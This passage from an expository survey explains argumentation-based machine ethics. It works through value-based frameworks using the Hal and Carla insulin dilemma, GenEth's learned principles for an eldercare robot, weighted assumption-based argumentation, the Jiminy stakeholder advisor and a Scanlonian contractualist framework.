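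VAF = ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, P⟩

where V is a set of values, val(A) is the value that argument A promotes, and P is a set of audiences. He takes the word "audience" from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, and each audience is an ordering of the values. As in ASPIC+, a defeat is an attack that succeeds, but success now depends on the audience:

A defeats B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not rank val(B) above val(A).

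An attack therefore succeeds if the two arguments have the same value, or if the audience has not ranked their values. Deleting the attacks that fail leaves an ordinary Dung framework for that audience.

The four arguments about Hal are:

- **A (life):** Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their lives.
- **B (property):** It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights.
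- **C (property):** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
- **D (life):** Even if Hal is too poor to pay, he may take the insulin, because nobody should die of poverty.

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Without values, the only extension is {B, D}, so Hal is condemned, although Christie introduced D to help him. Both possible orderings of the values give better results.

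| | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| D attacks C | Succeeds | Fails |
| C attacks B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B attacks A | Fails | Succeeds |
| Accepted arguments | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |

An audience that puts life first agrees with Christie. D defeats C, so B survives but is too weak to defeat A. An audience that puts property first agrees with Coleman. D cannot defeat C, and C defeats B, so Hal may take the insulin provided he pays.

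The set {A, B, D} contains both A and its attacker B. Bench-Capon's definition of a conflict-free set allows this when the attack fails. So an audience can approve of what Hal does and still hold that infringing property rights is wrong. MAPEC has difficulty with this combination because it treats the violation as a counterargument to the principle.

A appears in both sets, so every audience accepts it. Bench-Capon calls such an argument objectively acceptable. It may still fail if the facts change. C assumes that Hal compensates Carla. If he cannot, C drops out, and Hal should die according to an audience that puts property first, because B then defeats A.

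Bench-Capon brings in facts by treating "fact" as a value that every audience must rank highest. Suppose somebody objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life. This objection has the same value as A, so it defeats A. If Carla has plenty of insulin, that fact defeats the objection, and no audience can reject that fact just because it would rather believe something else.

Bench-Capon also proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values. Each cycle then contains an attack by an argument with a lower-ranked value on one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. The proof requires the audience to rank all the values involved. Anna has not ranked the values behind the sofa and her neighbour's appointment, so the tie between them remains.

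### Hal's life and Carla's life

"Life" and "property" do not distinguish between Hal's interests and Carla's. In the larger model, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give each person separate values and derive thirteen arguments. Four of them are enough for q₂, where only Hal has money:

- **Take (Hal's life):** Hal should take the insulin to avoid his own death.
- **Leave (Carla's life):** Hal should not take it, to avoid Carla's death.
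- **Pay (Carla's life):** Hal should take it and compensate Carla, so that she survives.
- **Keep (Hal's freedom):** Hal should take it without compensating her, so that he still has money.

Keep attacks Pay, Pay attacks Leave, and Leave attacks Take. The published list omits Keep's attack on Pay, but the results depend on it.

An impartial audience ranks the two lives equally and above both people's freedom. Keep's attack on Pay then fails, Pay defeats Leave, and Take survives, so Hal takes the insulin and pays. Nothing has defeated Keep, so he still has a reason to hold on to his money. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon let an argument guide action only if none of its attacks has failed, which rules out Keep because its attack on Pay failed.

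A selfish Hal ranks his own freedom above Carla's life, so for him Keep defeats Pay. Leave survives but cannot defeat Take, because he ranks his own life highest. He takes the insulin and keeps his money, and Carla dies.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare five orderings, and call the impartial one "morally correct".

| Ordering | Values, highest first | Neither has money | Only Hal has money |
|---|---|---|---|
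| Impartial | Both lives, both freedoms | Leaves it | Takes it and pays |
| Self-interested | Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's freedom | Takes it | Takes it and pays |
| Selfish | Hal's life, Hal's freedom, Carla's life, Carla's freedom | Takes it | Takes it and does not pay |
| Noble | Carla's life, Hal's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's freedom | Leaves it | Takes it and pays |
| Sacrificial | Carla's life, Carla's freedom, Hal's life, Hal's freedom | Leaves it | Takes it and pays |

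When neither has money, the impartial verdict is that Hal must die so that Carla can live, which is surprising because the impartial audience values their lives equally. This happens because Leave attacks Take but Take does not attack Leave, and an attack between equal values succeeds. The two arguments recommend opposite actions, so each should attack the other. The impartial audience would then have two extensions, and neither choice would be wrong.

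A tie also fits the rest of the paper better. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend impartiality by arguing that people reasoning in the abstract don't know whether they will be Hal or Carla, so they have no reason to favour Carla. When they discuss legislation, they say that an impartial lawmaker would be indifferent between the two deaths.

Hal does not know whether Carla has money, which complicates his decision. For Atkinson and Bench-Capon, an ordering justifies an action only if it supports that action in every state Hal might be in. If he has money, he should take the insulin and pay. If he has none, the impartial ordering supports taking it in q₁, where Carla can buy more, and leaving it in q₀, where she cannot. They conclude that taking it is "morally excusable" but not certain to be correct. With mutual attack, taking it would be right in q₁ and permissible in q₀, so he would need no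 excuse. Neither version accounts for how likely Carla is to have no money, which most people in Hal's position would want to know.

### Violations that an agent can defend

The same reasoning can help design rules. A law against taking insulin without compensation would leave Hal to die if he had no money, even when Carla could easily buy more. Atkinson and Bench-Capon find that a law permitting him to take it, but requiring him to compensate her if he can, leads to a desirable outcome from all four starting states. The law's one fault is that it favours Carla when both have money.

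No legislator can foresee every situation. In *Rules are Made to be Broken*, Bench-Capon and Modgil criticise the two usual ways of making software agents follow norms: removing the forbidden actions, and giving the agents rules backed by penalties. For example, a town that puts bollards at the entrance to a park removes the option of driving in. One can prove that no car will hit a visitor there, as long as the model covers everything that happens. But if a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also stop the ambulance. A sign threatening a fine would let the ambulance in, but would give the driver a reason to hesitate.

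Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason about the values that a norm serves. The scheme can then produce arguments for breaking the norm, as it can for any other action. If a visitor has collapsed in the park, for example, it can produce the argument that the driver should enter because this would bring the ambulance to her, allow treatment and promote the safety of people in the park, which is the same value that the ban on vehicles exists to promote.

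An agent that has a good reason to break a rule must also decide how to break it. Hal could smash Carla's window or use the key under the flowerpot. He could take all her insulin or one dose, and he could leave a note or say nothing. The critical questions about alternatives and side effects give him reasons to choose the key, the single dose and the note. If he treats the property rule as simply defeated, he has no reason to prefer these options.

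Thomas Aquinas, whom Bench-Capon and Modgil quote, held that taking another's property in urgent need is not properly theft. On this view, Hal breaks no rule, and his need works as an undercut. This account is simpler, but it makes it harder to explain why Hal should compensate Carla.

The scheme can also represent violations that nobody would defend. The night porter who told Daniel where Ruth was could argue that answering would end the call and let him watch his film, which would promote his own pleasure. This argument succeeds only for an audience that ranks the porter's pleasure above Ruth's privacy. Whether a violation is justified therefore depends on which audiences count.

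Penalties affect the same calculation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a simulation in which the State gives insulin to anyone who has none, and fines people who take another person's insulin without compensating them. The State's insulin keeps Carla out of danger, so Hal compensates her voluntarily only if he is noble or sacrificial. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest adding a value for the social stigma of being fined. Even a selfish Hal would compensate her if he cared enough about that stigma. But an ambulance driver who cared that much about fines might stay outside the park.

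### Which orderings are acceptable

A critic can object that this framework only returns the preferences that its user puts in. Selfish Hal and impartial Hal have the same arguments and facts, and both apply the definitions correctly, but only one of them saves Carla.

In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon regard some of this dependence as a merit. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's observation that our beliefs have to fit the world, whereas in acting we try to make the world fit our desires. Disputes about what happened have right answers because there is only one past, but many futures are possible, and people can prefer different ones without reasoning badly. Someone who wants a tax rise, for example, may care more about equality than about economic growth. This explains why reasonable audiences can disagree, but it does not show what is wrong with selfish Hal,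 whose reasoning is equally consistent.

Bench-Capon and Modgil exclude him by adopting a restriction from the work on Hal and Carla, under which an agent may not rank its own lesser values above other people's more important values. This rules out the selfish ordering and leaves the other four. The restriction needs a prior ranking of life above freedom, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify by noting that only the living can exercise freedom. That is a good reason, but many values are not related in this way. For example, when Daniel wants to say goodbye to his aunt before a year abroad, neither his farewell nor her privacy is a precondition of the other.

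One can also get around the restriction by relabelling the value an action promotes. Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss Aesop's fable, in which an ant stores food all summer while a grasshopper sings, and in winter the ant refuses to feed her. If the refusal promotes only the ant's pleasure, the restriction forbids it, because the grasshopper's life matters more. But they point out that one could instead describe the refusal as promoting justice, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming. One could also say that the ant enjoyed her singing and owes her something in return, in which case justice requires him to feed her. The modeller therefore has to decide which values each action promotes before the ordering can settle the case. Selfish Hal could likewise describe keeping his money as "prudence" and claim that prudence is an important value. An opponent can use the critical questions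 to challenge this label, but the questions do not determine whether it is correct.

Bench-Capon and Modgil propose learning acceptable orderings of values from court decisions and from stories with a moral. A judge's choice between two sound arguments often shows which value has priority in law, and one existing program searches for the ordering that best explains a set of cases. Bench-Capon and Modgil do not recommend ordinary machine learning, because it finds rules that hold in most cases, whereas a single important precedent can establish an exception.

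Both sources have limits. The fable and the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son fit the same transition system, but the ant turns the grasshopper away, while the father feeds the son who wasted his inheritance. The son repents, which may explain the difference, but a program would need the information that repentance matters. Courts can also be wrong. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention Gandhi and Mandela, whose violations the authorities did not accept as justified. An agent that had learned its values from South African courts under apartheid would probably have sided with the authorities.

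Later work makes the ordering open to argument. *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2019) allows arguments to attack attacks as well as other arguments. "Life matters more than property" could then attack B's attack on A, and an opponent could reply to it. The paper also interprets promoting a value as meeting a need, so the parties can discuss something other than their preferences. An opponent who rejects every such reason can still keep the old ordering, but must defend it openly.

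Somebody also has to decide whose ordering of values a robot should use. Bench-Capon and Modgil treat software agents as proxies for people, and call the agents' reasoning "quasi-moral" because the values belong to those people. The robot in the care home works for Ruth, the other residents and the manager, who may all rank privacy differently. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish persuasion, in which the listener's ordering counts, from deliberation, in which the participants look for an ordering they can all accept. The care home needs deliberation, and it should take place before an emergency such as Ruth lying unconscious in the garden.

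## Duties satisfied and violated: the value-driven agent

One way to choose a care robot's values is to ask professional ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that machines should act on principles that a consensus of ethicists supports, and make no decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect a fair amount of agreement, because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. The ethicists judge particular cases, and a program called GenEth finds a principle that fits their judgements, so they do not have to state one themselves. A robot that chooses its actions with such a principle is a value-driven agent.

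### Learning a principle from cases

GenEth represents an action as a list of integers, one for each duty. A positive number shows how much the action satisfies the duty, a negative number shows how much it violates the duty, and 0 means it does neither. A case compares two actions by subtracting the worse action's numbers from the better one's.

Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, and the car should not interfere. Both options avoid a collision and leave the lane, but not interfering respects the driver's autonomy (1) and taking control violates it (−1). Subtracting the wrong option's values from the right option's gives (0, 0, 2) for the duties to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect autonomy. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane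 with nothing ahead, and the car should take control, which gives (0, 2, −2).

A principle is a list of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them meet all the minimums of at least one clause. GenEth learns the clauses as follows:

1. It starts with one clause that is so permissive that every action is preferable to every other.
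2. It raises the minimums until the clause rejects every case in which the better and worse actions have been swapped.
3. If the clause now also rejects a correct case, GenEth adds another clause and raises its minimums in the same way.

The two driving cases produce the clauses (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). Here −2 is the lowest possible difference, so it imposes no condition. If the ethicists judge two cases with the same numbers differently, they must name a further feature that distinguishes the cases or use finer degrees.

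The principle derived from six driving cases has five clauses. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, and under another, if it is better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Taking control from her is preferable under the first clause and leaving her in control is preferable under the second, so the principle treats the two actions as equal. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle.

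They use clauses because they had proved earlier that fixed weights for the duties cannot capture every pattern of judgement. But the driving cases do not need clauses. Weights of 1 for collisions, 2 for lanes, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed limits and 3 for imminent harm reproduce all six verdicts and also let the driver swerve.

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists, covering medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and on every question a majority agreed with it. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so the test partly measures how well the program fits the cases it was trained on.

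### Ruth refuses a pill

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied this method to a simulated robot and a real one. The robot turns its sensor data into yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery". A decision tree, for which the project's ethicist supplied examples, then gives each possible action its numbers. The robot sorts the actions by the learned principle and performs the first.

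Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, work through a situation that could easily arise with Ruth. It is time for her medication, the robot has reminded her, and she has refused. The robot's battery is full. It can charge, remind her again, engage her in some activity, warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or return to the position where it waits for tasks.

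| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two remaining duties, to interact with the patient and to prevent long immobility, have the value 0 throughout. The principle has ten clauses, and these six matter here:

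| Clause | The first action is preferable to the second if it |
|---|---|
| u₃ | respects autonomy at least 1 more, does at most 1 less good, is at most 3 worse on readiness, and is no worse otherwise |
| u₄ | does at least 1 more good, is at most 3 worse on readiness, and is no worse otherwise |
| u₅ | is at most 1 worse on readiness and no worse otherwise |
| u₇ | is at least 1 better on harm, at most 1 worse on commitments, at most 2 worse on good, and no worse on immobility |
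| u₈ | is at least 1 better on commitments, at most 3 worse on readiness, at most 2 worse on good, and no worse on harm or immobility |
| u₉ | is at least 3 better on readiness, at most 2 worse on good, and no worse otherwise |

Compared with charging, warning Ruth is 2 better on harm, 1 worse on readiness and 1 worse on autonomy. These differences satisfy clause u₇, and no clause favours charging over warning. The full ranking is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns her.

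How the actions rank depends on the situation. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives numbers for another situation, in which reminding is the only action that honours a commitment and all the others violate one. By u₈, reminding is then preferable to every alternative. The unmanned aircraft's ranking let a higher principle outweigh any number of lower ones, whereas these clauses limit how much an action may lose on some duties.

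### Attacks on assumptions

Liao and colleagues express this choice in assumption-based argumentation, where every attack has an assumption as its target. A framework has four parts, ⟨L, R, A, ¯⟩:

- L is a formal language.
- R is a set of rules σ₀ ← σ₁, …, σₘ. If σ₁ to σₘ all hold, so does σ₀, without exception.
- A ⊆ L is a set of assumptions, which a reasoner may adopt without proof and give up later.
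- The bar gives each assumption a contrary, which is the sentence that defeats it.

An argument T ⊢ σ uses the rules to derive the conclusion σ from a set of assumptions T. It attacks another argument if σ is the contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. For example, Anna's promise gives the rule meet ← promised, binding, where "binding" is the assumption that the promise still binds her and its contrary is "released". Ben texts her not to worry about tonight, which establishes "released" and so attacks her argument for going. Once the arguments and attacks are known, Dung's definitions apply as before.

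For the robot, let v(warn) be the assumption that the ethical consequences of warning Ruth are acceptable, with the contrary ¬v(warn), and similarly for the other actions. There are two kinds of rule:

- **Action rules**, such as warn ← v(warn): if the consequences of warning are acceptable, the robot should warn.
- **Principle rules**, such as ¬v(charge) ← u₇, v(warn): if the consequences of warning are acceptable, those of charging are not, because u₇ makes warning preferable.

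Only actions that satisfy at least one duty get rules, which excludes reminding and engaging. The other four actions produce ten arguments.

| Argument | Assumes | Concludes | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | v(charge) | charge | X₅, X₆, X₇ |
| X₂ | v(warn) | warn | – |
| X₃ | v(notify) | notify | X₈ |
| X₄ | v(seek) | seek task | X₉, X₁₀ |
| X₅ | v(warn) | ¬v(charge), by u₇ | – |
| X₆ | v(notify) | ¬v(charge), by u₇ | X₈ |
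| X₇ | v(seek) | ¬v(charge), by u₄ | X₉, X₁₀ |
| X₈ | v(warn) | ¬v(notify), by u₅ | – |
| X₉ | v(warn) | ¬v(seek), by u₇ | – |
| X₁₀ | v(notify) | ¬v(seek), by u₇ | X₈ |

No argument attacks the four that assume v(warn), and together those four attack the other six. The grounded extension is therefore {X₂, X₅, X₈, X₉}, and warning is the only justified action.

If somebody asks why the robot did not charge instead, the explanation is that X₅ defeats X₁. According to the premises of X₅, warning Ruth reduces harm, and under u₇ this matters more than readiness, even though the warning somewhat violates her autonomy. Both actions do equally badly on "do good", so that duty plays no part in the explanation.

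The quality of an explanation depends on which clause it cites. Liao and colleagues use u₅ to explain why warning is preferable to notifying, so their explanation is only that warning is no worse on any duty. But u₃ also applies, and it identifies the difference Ruth would care about, that notifying the overseer violates her autonomy more. By their definition, u₃ should produce its own rule here.

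### Does the translation change the choice?

Liao and colleagues offer a proof that an action can come first in the robot's order exactly when some extension justifies it. If one action is preferable to all the others, as warning is here, its arguments defeat every rival directly, so no argument depends on another to reinstate it. A program that compared the actions in pairs would reach the same result.

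The proof has two gaps. It assumes that the first action in an order is preferable to all the later ones, but u₅ allows small losses of readiness, which can add up. Suppose three errands would do Ruth equal good but leave the robot's readiness at 0, 1 and 2. By u₅, the first is preferable to the second and the second to the third, so the first errand can come first in the order. But it is not preferable to the third, and its argument cannot counter the attack from the third errand's argument, so the argumentation framework rightly excludes it.

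The second gap leads the framework to a worse choice. Suppose Ruth wants to be left alone, and the robot can either talk to her (good 1, autonomy −1) or go back to its waiting position (0 for every duty). Going back is preferable by u₃. But going back satisfies no duty, so the framework contains no argument for it and justifies talking to her instead.

Both cases are unintended results of the translation, which is meant to explain the robot's choices. GenEth could already explain them in part. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), it could show how two options compare on each ethical feature and then cite the principle. Anderson and Anderson add that one can trace a clause back to the cases it came from, which Liao and colleagues leave to future work. Tracing the clause would help Ruth's family more than knowing that X₂ belongs to an extension,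 because they could check whether the ethicists had considered anyone like her.

Argumentation is more useful when the robot has to decide what is true. Liao and colleagues imagine that its sensors report both a low battery and a full one. A full battery is evidence against a low one only if the battery is working normally, but a third sensor reports a fault. The fault defeats the argument from "full" to "not low" and so reinstates the low reading, a conflict that sorting the actions could not have resolved.

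The low battery changes the actions' numbers, but warning Ruth still comes first. Liao and colleagues state that the rules stay the same, although the new numbers require another rule. Charging is now 3 better on readiness than seeking a task, so u₉ makes it preferable, while u₄ still makes seeking a task preferable. The two actions therefore attack each other. If they were the only options, a robot with a low battery would have no reason to choose charging. The framework does make this fault in the principle easy to find.

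A more important limit is that the only possible objection to the assumption v(warn) is that some other action has better consequences. Suppose a nurse says that Ruth's pill is only a vitamin and that missing it does no harm. She is challenging the numbers under "minimise harm", but she has nothing to attack because no argument in the framework supports those numbers. If every number in that column were 0, seeking a task would be preferable to all the other actions, and the robot would leave Ruth alone. The clauses cannot be attacked either, because Liao and colleagues treat only the consequences of actions as assumptions "for simplicity". If the framework allowed objections to the numbers and the clauses, the robot's decisions could change for good reasons.

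### Weights on the facts

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes another care robot with a similar dilemma. A seriously ill patient refuses medication that would very likely help. The assumptions are now the principles, "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently". Beneficence supports giving the medication because the risk is high, while autonomy supports not giving it because the patient has refused. In these circumstances, the action each principle supports counts against the other principle. The principles therefore attack each other, and there are two stable extensions, one for each action. If the patient had not refused, a single extension would contain both principles.

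Baldi and colleagues add weights to help a person choose between the extensions. They deliberately assign weights only to facts about the situation, such as the degree of risk, and not to the principles. In their implementation, an attack weighs as much as the lightest fact used in the attacking argument. The user sets an inconsistency budget β, and the program may ignore any attacks that weigh no more than β. This limit applies to each attack's weight, not to their sum, so if β is 7, the program may ignore ten attacks of weight 7.

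Ignoring an attack can change the result, and the weights determine how large a budget each result needs. Suppose a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. With a budget of 0, this ring has no stable extension. A budget of 1 lets us ignore b's attack on c, which makes {b, c} stable. A budget of 2 also allows {a, b}, and a budget of 4 also allows {a, c}.

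The weights do not help in this way with the patient. Baldi and colleagues set the risk at 7 and the refusal at 9. Each attack uses both facts and takes the smaller weight, 7, so the two attacks would be equal whatever the numbers. A budget of 7 only adds a third extension, which contains both principles and recommends both giving the medication and withholding it.

The program's advice comes from comparing the weights of two arguments, without using the attacks or the budget. The argument for giving the medication has weight 7, based on the risk, and the argument for not giving it has weight 9, based on the refusal. Baldi and colleagues conclude that the robot is "slightly" better advised not to give it, although a human operator may decide otherwise.

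This comparison also brings back the weighting of principles that Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid. Comparing a refusal of 9 with a risk of 7 requires deciding how much refusal is worth how much risk, and so how much autonomy is worth how much beneficence. The patient's reduced mental capacity increases the risk score but leaves the weight of the refusal unchanged, although many doctors would first want to know whether he understood what he was refusing.

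A separate system of fuzzy rules turns ratings of the patient's condition into a risk score. Baldi and colleagues report a score of 95% for a patient with these ratings, but they assume 70% for the same ratings in the weighted example. With 95%, the advice would be to give the medication.

They have published their program, which runs on the logic solver clingo, but have tried it only on constructed examples like this one. They have not yet shown that it computes the extensions correctly or analysed how its running time grows. They hope to apply it to medical triage, where small differences in a score could decide who is treated first. The fuzzy rules would therefore need at least as much checking as the arguments.

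## Whose arguments count: stakeholders and reasonable rejection

GenEth learns its principles from ethicists, so Ruth has no say in how the robot weighs her refusal. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a machine consider the views of everyone with a stake in what it does. The program it describes advises another machine, as Jiminy Cricket advises Pinocchio, and ranks the stakeholders only if their arguments do not settle the matter.

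### A council of avatars

The stakeholders include the regulators who decide what the machine may legally do, the companies that build it and are responsible for it, and the people who own it, use it or share a building with it. Liao and colleagues argue that if one of these parties set the rules alone, the rules would favour that party. They also reject majority voting and any fixed ranking of the parties, such as one that always puts the law before the manufacturer.

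Stakeholders can't be consulted on every decision the machine makes, so each supplies a set of norms in advance, which Liao and colleagues call the stakeholder's "avatar". The norms can come from any moral theory or none. The public can inspect the norms, but the machine can handle only situations that somebody foresaw.

There are three kinds of norm:

- A regulative norm creates an obligation. For example, a device that collects data should protect its users' privacy.
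- A constitutive norm defines what counts as what. For example, a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there.
- A permissive norm makes an exception to an obligation. For example, a professional may break a client's confidence if the client is a danger to others.

The program builds arguments by applying norms to facts that all the stakeholders accept. Facts have the highest priority, and conclusions from constitutive and permissive norms outrank obligations. Without this order, a company's duty to trade honestly could count as evidence that it trades honestly. A moral dilemma exists if the extensions contain conflicting obligations.

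### Three steps towards agreement

In their manuscript, Liao and colleagues analyse a case in which a smart speaker collects its users' data and detects signs of a danger that could kill many people. The manufacturer is registered in Norway. The stakeholders' norms yield five arguments.

| Argument | Whose norm | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The law | The manufacturer made the speaker, so the speaker should comply with the law. |
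| Privacy | The user | The speaker collects user data, so it should protect its users' privacy. |
| Report | The user | The speaker has found signs of a grave danger, so it should report them to the authorities. |
| Collect | The manufacturer | The speaker has found signs of a grave danger, so it should collect data without the users' permission. |
| Business | The manufacturer | The company is registered in Norway, so it counts as doing business there. |

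Comply and Privacy attack each other, as do Collect and Privacy. Collect also attacks Comply, and Privacy attacks Report, but these two attacks are one-way.

The program first considers each stakeholder separately. The law's norms recommend complying with the law, and the manufacturer's norms recommend collecting the data. The user's norms recommend protecting privacy, because Privacy defeats Report. These recommendations conflict, so the program takes up to three more steps.

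| Step | Change to the framework | What the preferred extensions recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put all the arguments together | Adds attacks between different stakeholders' arguments | Collect and report, *or* protect privacy |
| 2. Combine the stakeholders' norms | Adds an argument, along with its attacks | Comply, report and follow the GDPR, *or* collect and report, *or* protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
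| 3. Rank the stakeholders | Removes or reverses attacks | Comply, report and follow the GDPR |

After step 1, complying with the law is no longer an option. Only Privacy could defend Comply against Collect, but Privacy also attacks Comply.

In step 2, a single argument may use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and a legal norm requires companies that do so to follow the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Together, these norms imply that the company must follow the GDPR, which neither stakeholder's norms could establish alone. This new argument and Collect attack each other, so the new argument can defend Comply, and complying with the law becomes an option again. Combining the norms has made the dilemma worse, because the speaker now has three options instead of two.

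Step 3 uses rules that belong to Jiminy and not to any of the other stakeholders. In this example there are three:

- If the device collects user data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If there are signs of a grave danger, the law outranks the user.
- If there are no such signs, the user outranks the law.

The first two rules apply. When a lower-ranked stakeholder's argument attacks a higher-ranked one's, the attack fails and the target defeats the attacker. Comply therefore defeats both Privacy and Collect. Once Privacy is defeated, nothing defeats Report, so the speaker reports the danger even though none of the legal norms in the example requires it to. Reporting was the user's own norm, which her concern for privacy had defeated until the law overruled that concern.

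The paper's abstract lists the three steps as adding arguments, adding attacks and revising attacks, but the first two are in the wrong order. The definitions and the closing summary put adding attacks first.

Combining norms can also resolve a dilemma. In a variant of the example, the law has no GDPR norm but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. This permission and the manufacturer's norm together defeat Privacy. Liao and colleagues report that only one extension remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and reports the danger.

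That result holds only if the permission to neglect privacy also defeats Collect. This attack does not follow from the conflicts they list and is hard to justify, because permission to neglect privacy is no reason against collecting data. Without the attack there is still only one extension, but Collect now defeats Comply, and the speaker should report the danger and collect data without permission.

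In the corrected variant, the recommendation also depends on when the program stops. Liao and colleagues suggest that in sensitive applications it could stop at the earliest step that resolves the dilemma, so that it favours some stakeholders over others only if it has to. Under that rule, it would stop at step 2 and recommend collecting the data. If it went on to step 3, the law would outrank the manufacturer, Comply would defeat Collect, and the speaker would comply with the law. But Liao and colleagues expect later steps to give better recommendations in general, which is a reason not to stop early.

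For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues propose going through the steps in order and using the latest recommendation when time runs out. They also allow the designer to specify final defaults if a dilemma remains after the stakeholders have been ranked, since the designer knows in advance which kinds of situation the program will handle.

### Scanlon's test

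Jiminy accepts norms from any moral theory. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, start from one theory, the contractualism of the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. According to Scanlon, an action is permissible if we can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He places three limits on the reasons for rejecting a principle:

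- They must be **personal**, which means they concern the interests of the people affected. The beauty of a valley that nobody will ever see does not count.
- They must be **individual**. One person may object to what a principle does to her, but nobody may add up small burdens on many people into one large objection.
- They must be **generic**. They concern how the principle would affect anyone in that position, and not one person's peculiar tastes.

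The people affected often cannot meet to negotiate, but someone can imagine what each of them would accept. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues represent it in ASPIC+, with the following definitions:

- ValProp(α, v, p) is how strongly person α takes the fact p to promote or violate the value v.
- ValLimit(α, v) is the least strength at which α would raise the matter.
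- p_v(α) is the moral reason that p gives α because of v. It becomes a premise if ValProp(α, v, p) is at least ValLimit(α, v).
- a stands for performing the action, and ¬a for not performing it. Both may appear only as conclusions, so that nobody can use the outcome as a premise in deciding it.
- A contractualist argument concludes a or ¬a and contains at least one moral reason. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend exactly one, whose ValProp is then the argument's strength.

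They also recommend treating all non-moral facts as axioms, which no argument can attack. The framework then handles only moral disagreement, and the facts have to be established outside it.

ValProp and ValLimit come from earlier work in which each person has a separate framework and the group accepts only arguments that are accepted in every framework. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider this too cautious for moral questions. Suppose a self-driving car must either run over a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The owner has a weak argument against swerving, and if it is accepted in the owner's framework, the group may accept no argument for either action. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues therefore put everyone's reasons into one framework, where the pedestrian's argument can defeat the owner's.

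In this shared framework, a stronger argument defeats any number of weaker ones. If a thousand people each owned a share of the car, the pedestrian's argument would still defeat theirs. This follows from Scanlon's ban on adding up objections.

### A secret cigarette

In the household example, someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and a home assistant knows. The smoker's partner is now talking to the assistant, which has to decide whether to reveal this. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider only privacy and autonomy, and set every ValLimit to 2. They give ValProp these values for the information about the cigarette:

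| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the limit, so it is excluded. The other three reasons become premises, and four rules determine what anyone can conclude from them. In each rule, x can be either person.

1. If x owns the information and is not the one receiving it, x has a privacy concern.
2. If x has a privacy concern and a strong enough privacy reason, the assistant should not disclose the information.
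3. If x owns the information and has consented, rule 2 does not apply to x.
4. If x would receive the information and has a strong enough autonomy reason, the assistant should disclose it.

Rules 1 and 2 give the smoker an argument of strength 3 for silence. Rule 4 gives the partner an argument of strength 2 for disclosure, because people who know more can make better-informed choices. The smoker's autonomy reason supports no conclusion, since the smoker is not receiving the information. The two arguments rebut each other, but the partner's is weaker, so its attack fails. The grounded extension contains the smoker's argument, so the assistant should not tell the partner.

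Small changes to the case can change the result. If the smoker had consented, rule 3 would undercut the argument for silence, and the assistant should tell. If the smoker's privacy had a weight of 2, the two arguments would defeat each other, and the grounded extension would contain neither. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not specify a default for such ties, but in practice, saying nothing has the same result as choosing silence.

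The partner most likely wants to know out of concern for the smoker's lungs, but that concern plays no part. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues hold that one person cannot object to an action solely because it physically harms another. But they also praise Scanlon's theory for recognising concern for others as an interest. To respect both points, a modeller would have to separate the partner's own distress from the harm to the smoker and assign a weight only to the distress.

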